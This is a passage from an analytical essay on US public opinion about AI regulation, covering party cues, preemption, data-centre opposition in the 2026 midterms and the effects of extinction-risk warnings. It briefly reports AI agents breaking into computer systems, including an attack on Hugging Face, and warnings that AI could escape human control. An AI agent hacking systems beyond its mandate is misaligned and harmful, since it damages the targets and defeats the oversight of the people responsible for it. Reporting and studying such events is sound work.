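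Republicans have also favoured regulation even after hearing the administration's argument against it. In July 2025 the White House argued in a plan that regulation would keep the United States from dominating AI. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a survey that found people receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities of both parties still backed all five of the proposals before Congress that the survey tested.

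### Republicans against preemption

Many of Trump's voters already opposed preemption when he backed it. In May 2025, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the polling firm Echelon Insights found strong opposition to the ten-year ban (*New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws*, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, polled voters in June, September and November and found opposition in both parties each time. In a December poll of 2,257 likely voters commissioned by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said a Democrat in Congress would be less attractive to them after voting for preemption, Common Dreams reports.

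All three sponsors opposed preemption, and an advocate can word a question to favour its own side. One of the institute's figures is also less dramatic than the institute's description of it. NOTUS reports that more than 40% of Trump voters opposed blocking state laws, while Michael Toscano of the institute said they were against it "by a wide margin". Both statements could be true if, say, 43% were opposed, 25% were in favour and the rest were unsure. But then about a third of Trump voters would have had no opinion, and a cue should move those voters most easily.

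The institute's larger survey came out the month after Trump's order. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) questioned almost 6,200 people, some in a national sample and the rest in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. They showed participants statements about AI by five well-known people without naming the speakers.

| Author of the statement | Gist | Agreed |
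| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must exercise moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and enriches an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | America must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

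With the names removed, the statement from Hawley, the dissenting Republican senator, did 9 points better than the one from Sacks, the president's adviser. That suggests Hawley's message was closer to what people already thought, and that Sacks' would depend more on people knowing who wrote it. But the statements also differ in other ways. Leo asks for so little that his is hard to reject, and Hawley's is much angrier than the rest. Nobody in the survey saw the statements with names attached, so it can't show how much a name would have helped. Toscano and Stone could have tested elite cues on AI by showing the names to a random half of the sample.

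A different experiment asked participants whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a Democratic or Republican candidate in their own district who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws (preemption), or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republicans as a whole were about neutral on preemption, but their reactions differed by state. In the 17 states that Trump won most heavily, Republican-leaning voters reacted very badly to a Republican who supported preemption, while those in the states where Trump did worst favoured such a candidate.

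This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if Republicans had taken their view of preemption from Trump. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, but that problem should be about the same in every state. One explanation is local interest, since preemption would cancel laws passed by Republicans in Utah and by Democrats in California. A Republican who wanted her own side to write the rules would oppose preemption in Utah and support it in California, even if she had heard nothing from Trump.

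### How divided leaders could produce the same result

The pattern is also consistent with Republicans who follow their leaders closely but have different leaders to follow. Suppose that hearing a trusted Republican's position moves support for preemption by 12 points in his direction, and that half of Republicans everywhere know that Trump is in favour. In red states, 70% also hear a Republican governor or legislator argue against it, while in blue states only 10% do. If the two effects simply add up, support changes by

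$$12 \times (0.5 - 0.7) = -2.4 \text{ points in red states}$$

$$12 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = +4.8 \text{ points in blue states}$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Trump loses ground in his best states even though every Republican follows a cue. The politicians who spoke to NOTUS fit the idea fairly well. Those most protective of the states came from Florida, Louisiana and Utah, while Mike Lawler of New York wanted a federal framework but wasn't firmly against states having a say. However, these are only a handful of people whom a reporter happened to interview.

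To separate the explanations, a pollster could compare red states where prominent Republicans attacked preemption with red states where they kept quiet. Opposition should appear in both groups if local interest explains it, but mainly in the first if divided cues do. The pollster could also ask Republicans in the same state which of their leaders they had heard on the subject.

### Data centres and the 2026 elections

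Party leaders disagree more clearly about data centres than about other AI issues. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If voters follow their parties on any AI issue, they should do so on data centres.

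Republican voters, at least, were not following their party's leaders on data centres. Annenberg found that between early spring and midsummer 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), so the rise didn't come from interviewing different people.

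Republicans moved 15 points away from their party's position, while Democrats moved 12 points toward theirs. The Democratic shift does not by itself show that voters followed their leaders, because whatever moved Republicans, perhaps electricity bills or local protests, probably moved Democrats too. In January, Toscano and Stone had seen little sign that data centres were a national issue for Republicans, though they thought higher energy bills might change that.

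Democrats were still more opposed to data centres than Republicans, and cues may explain some of that difference. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article in The Conversation by the researchers who ran the survey. Asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 13% a broader distrust of AI and its industry. Democrats and Republicans were divided over the environment long before data centres became an issue, so a gap could arise without new cues.

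Trump kept supporting data centres and told Americans that places without them could expect crime and squalor. But many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction as the elections approached. These candidates seem to have moved toward their voters.

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Candidates who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups favouring faster AI development spent heavily but had trouble turning the money into victories. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports building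 data centres, points out in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of these were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

Newsweek goes further and claims that the lawmakers most in favour of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. Its evidence is that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans (87%) were boosters, but testing the claim also requires the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also around 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. The losers also tended to come from competitive districts, where incumbents are most likely to lose in a bad year for their party.

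Voters were unhappy for reasons that had little to do with AI. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that they were dissatisfied with the economy and the cost of living, and described the election as a referendum on Trump. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. But like Truman's supporters in 1948, some of them may have chosen the candidate first and the policy afterwards.

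The exit polls are more useful for showing how Republicans voted when they disagreed with their party. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor, and most Republicans opposed having a new one in their area. They voted overwhelmingly for Republicans anyway. This fits Lenz's finding that voters rarely leave a politician over a policy. But Lenz's voters usually went on to adopt the politician's view, and these Republicans had not. Zaller's later idea that partisans tolerate the parts of a programme they don't care for describes them better.

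### Do people know which party to follow?

A party cue works only if people trust the party on the subject, and they are unsure about the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten of each said neither was. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a *New York Times*/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small advantage on AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

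The result again depends on which answers the pollster offers. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, 84% of Republicans chose their own. A poll that doesn't offer "neither" makes party loyalty on AI look stronger than it is, because people who would have chosen that answer name their own party instead.

The sharper test is whether Democrats and Republicans are further apart among people who follow politics closely than among people who don't. The published results of these polls don't include that comparison. Annenberg breaks its figures down by party, age and use of AI, but not by political awareness. Divisions among Republican leaders would also complicate the test. On preemption, attentive Republicans would have heard both Trump and his Republican critics, so they might disagree more among themselves without being further from Democrats on average.

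### The experiment that would settle more

It isn't clear that anyone has yet run a randomised experiment on party cues and AI policy. The nearest thing is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to see whether partisans would excuse their own side. It then measured opinions on AI, including support for an immediate halt to the development of powerful systems. In one group of 1,477 people, who liked the Republican Party far better than the Democratic one, 41% supported the halt. But the experiment varied which party had misused AI, not what party leaders said about AI policy. Someone who wants stricter rules after reading about a fake video may be reacting to the video, whichever party made it.

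Pollsters have sometimes stated the parties' positions in the question. In its December 2025 poll, Demand Progress (2025) explained that Republicans wanted to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and Democrats opposed it, and gave each side's reasons. Every respondent received that explanation, so the poll has no comparison group.

Preemption would suit a proper experiment because Republican leaders really are divided over it. As Barber and Pope did with Trump's contradictory positions, a researcher could truthfully give Republicans cues in either direction. One group would read only a neutral description of the policy. A second would also learn that Trump supports it, a third that 17 Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium, and a fourth would learn both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, at the usual 95% level of confidence, each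 group needs about

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people. Four groups would take almost 6,300 Republicans, slightly more than everyone in Toscano and Stone's survey. With 400 per group, the researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points.

A week or two before the experiment, a researcher should ask participants what they know about politics and where they think Trump and their governor stand on preemption. Those who already know Trump's position may not react to hearing it again. She should also ask everyone whether AI is moving too fast, since Trump might persuade Republicans to accept preemption without making them any less worried. Democrats would need separate groups, one that hears only Trump's position and another that hears only Democratic leaders' position, to show whether they were following their own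 party or reacting against Trump's.

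## Warnings from researchers and technology executives

Most scientists and heads of AI companies are not publicly identified with a party, so their warnings could have raised concern among both Democrats and Republicans. Comparing the two parties would not reveal that effect.

A warning about AI can raise concern in three ways. People may trust whoever gives it, find its reasons convincing, or think about AI more because they keep hearing about it. Only the first is an elite cue. Someone who would find the same argument convincing from a stranger is responding to the argument, not to who made it.

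To measure one of these effects, a researcher has to vary it while holding the other two constant. Changing only the name on a warning isolates the source, and keeping the speaker but changing the reasons isolates the argument. To isolate attention, she would repeat the same speaker's warning to some people more often than to others. Suppose 40% of people are worried after reading a neutral article about AI, 45% after reading an unsigned warning, and 48% after reading the same warning signed by a famous scientist. The argument has added 5 points and the name 3. If the comparison group had read nothing, some of the 5 points might have come from just being reminded of AI. (These figures are invented.)

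### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award in computer science.

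On 2 and 3 June the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

The 59% agreement doesn't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because Rethink Priorities had no earlier results for the same question and no comparison group. Many of those who agreed may have already held that view, or found the statement reasonable when they first read it in the survey. Either way, they could have agreed without knowing who had signed it.

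*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two later polls with the same wording. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed, while in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40% did. These figures don't show that support rose and then fell sharply, because the polls sampled different groups and Rethink Priorities had already found that the youngest adults were the least likely to agree.

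A better piece of evidence comes from a question that Rethink Priorities asked both before and after the statement, in mid-April and early June. It asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects on their daily lives, and compared the two sets of answers with a measure called the *probability of superiority*. Pick one person at random from each survey, and let $J$ and $A$ be how worried the June and April respondents are. The measure is

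$$P(J > A) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(J = A)$$

so 50% means no overall change. The estimate was 52%. In June, 68% of people still worried only a little or not at all.

This also narrows down when concern rose in 2023. Pew's measure rose 14 points between December 2022 and summer 2023. If both pollsters are right, most of that increase probably happened before mid-April or after early June, not in the few days around the statement. But the pollsters asked different questions, and a week may be too short for such news to reach people who rarely follow it.

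Rethink Priorities switched from verbal answers to percentages between the earlier survey and the one in June, so comparing their results directly could make the effect look much bigger. In the earlier survey, 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, the median estimate of its chance by 2100 was 15%, and only about 13% of people put it at exactly zero. However, the most common answer was around 1%, which many people would describe as not at all likely.

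People who disagreed with the statement mostly objected to its argument. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports how a new sample explained their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Many rejected the comparison with nuclear war in particular, so they might still support action on AI. None of the common objections was about the people who had signed. This is only weak evidence that the signatories didn't matter, because Cohen's students also didn't mention the source when they explained their opinions.

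Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings like this one got plenty of press coverage but did little to interest the public in regulation. Their main evidence is search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the statement, an open letter calling for a pause, and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

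Searches are a poor measure of concern, because someone can hear a warning on television, believe it, and never look it up. They are better evidence of attention, and they suggest that the warnings led few people to learn about regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want to mobilise the public with other messages, so they had a reason to look for this result, but it is consistent with Rethink Priorities' surveys, in which answers changed little.

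### Extinction, jobs and children

Experimental results are more favourable to extinction warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

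The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a 1-to-10 scale in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31 points. That increase was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

Some critics of extinction warnings say that they distract people from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms were by 0.42 points out of 10, which fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment found no such drop. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they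 had read.

These effects come from comparisons with people who read nothing, so they combine the effect of the argument with the effect of thinking about AI at all. Comparing the extinction group with participants who read about bias or misinformation would come closer to isolating the argument, because both groups had just been thinking about AI. The experiments do show that reading five extinction warnings in a row can raise concern about extinction.

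Trippenbach and colleagues tested the argument differently, by making messages compete. In October 2025 they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and the least compelling in each. In the simplest way of scoring such choices, a message gets

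$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

and a score of zero means that people picked it as best and worst equally often. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, below mental health, inequality and weapons of mass destruction, though it managed fourth place among people aged 18 to 24.

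This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi. A message can raise concern and still rank below one about someone's job, and a forced ranking puts something last even if every message works. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is a small problem. Wording is a bigger one, because only three messages represented each theme. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. Participants were also predicting what would move them to act, and nobody checked whether they did.

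### Scientist or journalist

Neither of those studies varied the speaker. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment that randomly varies both what a media message says about AI and who delivers it. The messages concern racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models. This design lets researchers estimate the effects of the source and the argument separately, and check whether a particular argument works better from a particular speaker.

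*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) used the same kind of design with 2,142 Americans. Four groups read a text from either a scientist or a news outlet saying that AI either helps or harms the environment. A fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows the difference from the group that read nothing.

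| | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The source changed the results by 2 points or less (compare the figures within each row), while the argument changed them by around 50 points (compare the figures within each column). Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the source made a clear difference to only one: whether people would prefer a refrigerator with AI.

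The bad news about the environment also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, on a scale of the same length. Concern about one harm can apparently spread to AI in general, and this may be happening with concern about data centres too.

Sources may still matter despite this result. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so participants in both groups could attribute the findings to scientists. Neither source represented a party or was selling a product, and people rarely have strong feelings about unnamed scientists or reporters. The source could make a difference in the climate experiment by Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, where the speakers included party leaders and the military. An experiment that attributed the warning to Sam Altman might give a very different result from one that attributed it to "a scientist".

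### Tests that change everything at once

Several groups that want to raise concern about AI have tested their own material, but their tests do not separate the effects of the source, the argument and attention to the topic. The Existential Risk Observatory showed news articles and videos about AI to ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands, and asked them before and afterwards how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

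The study had no comparison group, and asking people the same question before and after a warning makes it fairly obvious which answer the researchers hope for. The study also counted the people who ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction after the warning, an average of 40%, without subtracting those who ranked it lower. Even random changes in people's answers would have produced some successes on that measure.

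Readers of the study disagreed about why one CNN video did so well. One reader pointed to Stephen Hawking's scientific reputation, and another to the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appeared in it. Settling the question would have required a second version in which someone else spoke the same words.

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares conducted two surveys of the audience for a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

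Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one step, because people chose among seven ranges. Estimates shifted most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, of whom 60% gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

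People who attend an evening talk based on a book with that title are not typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and possible pressure on the audience to agree. The difference between newcomers and experts is more interesting because it fits the idea that people with little information are the easiest to persuade once a message reaches them. But a talk gives them an hour of argument as well as the speaker's authority, so authority alone may not explain the difference.

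The research firm Engagious compared one source with one argument more directly, though imperfectly. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In late July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were warning of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

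For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which most participants hadn't heard. According to the firm, the story made catastrophe seem plausible to people who had taken it for fearmongering. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI made people dumber with the claim that it was dehumanising. The groups were small, and the firm was looking for the message that worked best, so the difference between the two rounds can only suggest that an event persuades conservatives more than an executive's word does.

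Conservatives were unmoved by the executives in July, well before Trump dismissed their September warnings, so his response can't be the reason. Participants in the same round also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so the executives' authority was not needed to win their support.

### When the person warning also sells the product

Most young Americans don't trust the people who run AI companies. In an August 2026 poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab, about 75% didn't trust Amodei to deal with AI responsibly, and about 70% said the same of Altman and Musk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had the lowest distrust rate of the nine people listed, at 65%, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Older people may differ, but distrust isn't limited to the young. In Demand Progress's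 December 2025 poll, only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, Common Dreams reports.

Someone can distrust an executive to act responsibly and still believe his warning, much as she might believe a tobacco executive who said that cigarettes kill. What should matter to her is whether he would give the warning anyway. If she follows the rules of probability, she updates like this:

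$$\frac{P(\text{danger} \mid \text{warning})}{P(\text{no danger} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{no danger})} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger})}$$

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous, and that an executive would speak up with a chance of 0.6 if it were. If she thinks he would hardly ever criticise his own product without cause, and puts that chance at 0.2, his warning raises her estimate to 43%. If she suspects that talk of danger is good advertising for a powerful product, and puts it at 0.5, her estimate rises only to 23%. (These numbers are invented too.)

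In September 2026, POLITICO's pollsters asked people in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain whether employees of AI laboratories really believed that AI would kill everyone or were marketing their products. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that in all six countries more people thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing. Trump's voters were more likely than Kamala Harris's to call them marketing, even though Republicans were somewhat more trusting of AI companies in the Demand Progress poll. Republicans who think the companies are behaving well may see less reason for alarm, or Trump's voters may be taking their cue from him.

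The question was about employees, and people may well judge executives more harshly. An employee who resigns over safety gives up a job, so marketing is a less likely motive. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown keeps his company and might gain if new rules held back his competitors.

Independent researchers have less to gain than technology executives. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. The survey recorded whom people say they would listen to, but not whether they had heard from them. Many people get their information about AI from social media, where academic researchers may be hard to find.

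### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings became much more prominent in 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, the same month as the break-ins by AI agents. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could escape human control. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk quickly backed the idea of slowing down. Trump called the warnings a hoax.

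The best comparison of opinion before and after the essay comes from Reuters and Ipsos, who asked the same question in August and again in a poll that ended on 20 September. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August one was about the same size, the standard error of the difference is

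$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64 + 0.39 \times 0.61}{1{,}277}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 points, so chance alone could easily produce a rise of 3.

Lack of attention does not explain so small a change well. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People overstate how closely they follow the news, but even if half of them were exaggerating, about a third of the country had heard. If the warning had persuaded many of these people, the national figure should have moved by more than 3 points, unless Trump's dismissal was pushing others the other way. Dima reports that in POLITICO's poll of 13 to 15 September, 44% of Trump's 2024 voters favoured pausing AI development and 40% favoured continuing it.

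Reuters and Ipsos may also have asked the wrong question, because the September warnings were about losing control of future systems and the poll asked about AI's effect on society now. Polls on extinction, however, come from different organisations and use different wording. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters in late May and early June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In an October poll, 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who puts the chance at 20% could reasonably call extinction a high risk but not likely, so the 6-point difference may not be a rise.

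The October poll fits the idea that people learned from events. While 33% saw a high risk of extinction, 73%, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The agents had hacked computer systems in July. But hacking is also easier to believe in than extinction, and without an earlier poll, nobody can tell how many people feared it before July.

Jain's poll shows how little a belief in extinction may change what people want from politics. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name it. That leaves about 2% who did both. So of the voters who thought AI would probably end humanity, roughly

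$$\frac{27 - 25}{27} \approx 7\%$$

made it a top issue, barely more than among voters in general. Rounding makes the figure imprecise, but even at twice that level most of these voters would be putting other things first. An elite warning could therefore succeed completely in changing what people believe about AI and leave its salience where it was.

The July incidents make it harder to tell how much the warnings themselves affected public opinion. A survey in August already reflects some of the incidents' effect, and the people warning in September could point to the incidents as proof. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving people only the story of the break-ins, only the executives' call for a slowdown, both, or neither.

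### The public wanted a slowdown first

Altman's change of position gives another way to look for executives' influence on public opinion. In 2023 he signed the statement on extinction risk, but he also argued that Americans should cheer on OpenAI's success and that slowing it down would be foolish. That summer, 72% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that elite and popular opinion seemed to have diverged.

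Most voters agreed with the executives about the danger but not about the remedy. They seem to have accepted the part of Altman's message that matched what they already thought. If they had been following him as a trusted source, they would have accepted his position on both.

By September 2026 Altman agreed with the public about a slowdown. If people took their views on this from executives like him, support should have risen sharply. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad one, with the rest unsure or not answering. The wording differs too much from 2023 to conclude that support has fallen, but there is no sign of a sharp rise. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults a few days after the essay, likewise found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and tended not to trust AI companies to manage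 it on their own.

People outside the United States also wanted AI regulated before the latest warnings. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, surveyed people in 11 countries in spring 2024. A majority in every country favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents' support for strict rules on AI at work depended heavily on how AI would affect jobs. It was highest when AI cut jobs without raising firms' profits, and much lower when AI also created jobs.

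All of these surveys were conducted after the first prominent warnings, though. By the summer of 2023 Americans had heard from both Altman and the researchers behind the call for a pause, and by 2024 people in other countries had too. The public could have ignored the executives and still have gotten the idea of a slowdown from scientists. Ruling that out would have required a survey that asked about slowing AI down before anyone well known had proposed it.

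## Whether persuading elites comes first

People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about whom to persuade first. Elite cue theory seems to favor starting with elites, because if the public follows them, a campaign that wins over elites gets the public too. Elites can also be worth persuading even if nobody copies their opinions, because they vote, draft laws and run agencies. However, a campaign can spend a lot to win over someone whom half the public distrusts and may not follow.

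### A model with three quantities

The success of a campaign for a law to license AI developers can be measured by how many percentage points the campaign adds to the chance that Congress passes the law.

- $p$ is the effect of a public campaign that raises support for the law by 5 points.
- $d$ is the direct effect of persuading one elite, here a senator who then votes for the law, helps to draft it or bargains with colleagues over it.
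- $c$ is how far her endorsement moves public opinion, as a fraction of what the public campaign achieves. If it raises support by 4 points instead of 5, $c$ is 0.8.

Persuading the public is worth $p$, and persuading the senator is worth $d + cp$. Before costs, she is the better choice when

$$d > (1 - c)\,p$$

The table gives two examples with illustrative numbers. Persuading the senator costs 2 million dollars in both, and the public campaign costs 10 million.

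| | Strong cues | Weak cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senator's direct effect, $d$ | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of her cue, $c$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Effect of persuading the public, $p$ | 4 | 4 |
| Effect of persuading the senator, $d + cp$ | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Senator, effect per million dollars | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Public, effect per million dollars | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before costs, the two campaigns are about equally effective if cues are strong, and the public campaign is almost three times as effective if they are weak. Per dollar, persuading the senator is more effective in both cases. It remains the better buy until it costs 10.5 million dollars if cues are strong, but only until it costs 3.5 million if they are weak.

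Persuading elites can also come first when nobody follows them. If the senator chairs the committee that decides whether the law gets a vote, $d$ might be 5, and persuading her would then beat persuading the public by 5 to 4 even if $c$ is zero.

Strong cues help much less, however, if half the public distrusts her. Suppose her endorsement has its full effect of 0.8 on the half that trusts her and none on the rest. Then $c$ averages 0.4, and she is worth 2.6 instead of 4.2. If the other half reacts against her as strongly as the first half follows her, $c$ is zero and she is worth 1, which is less than in the weak-cue example.

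For most politicians, a $c$ of 0.8 is probably far too high. Suppose an endorsement that moves Republicans by 12 points in an experiment moves them by only 2.4 in practice. If Republicans make up a third of the public, the national shift is 0.8 points, so $c$ is 0.16.

Costs are just as uncertain. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) describes two groups that tried to choose the elites by spending on elections. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter regulation and spent more than $63 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which technology investors fund, wants lighter rules and spent at least $54 million. It backed 48 candidates, many of them in safe seats, and at least 41 won. Public First therefore spent roughly $3.7 million per candidate and Leading the Future roughly $1.1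 million, though neither figure shows what it costs to change a vote in Congress. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### Starting with elites

Those who favor starting with elites usually argue that AI is easier to keep out of party politics when the audience is small. Once voters think of AI safety as one party's cause, the other party's legislators have a reason to oppose it. Officials can also deal with a danger that few voters think about, as they do with asteroids.

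In September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht added several objections to a popular campaign in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that a movement needs simple, stable demands, but the rules that would make AI safer keep changing with the technology. If campaigners had united a few years ago behind a limit on the computing power used to train a model, that limit would be close to unworkable now. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen, so the movement's leaders would struggle to convince their followers that its demands should change.

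Leicht also thinks a movement could devalue existing support. A legislator who hears from 5,000 activists cares less about their votes than about the wider public mood they may represent. If she learns that AI safety organisations recruited them, she may stop believing that mood exists, even if it does.

His other worry is that people will blame careful experts for what activists say. Something like this happened to the Center for AI Safety, which hired the campaigner John Sherman to reach the public. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he spoke of burning down AI laboratories, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. (Sherman said he regretted the wording.)

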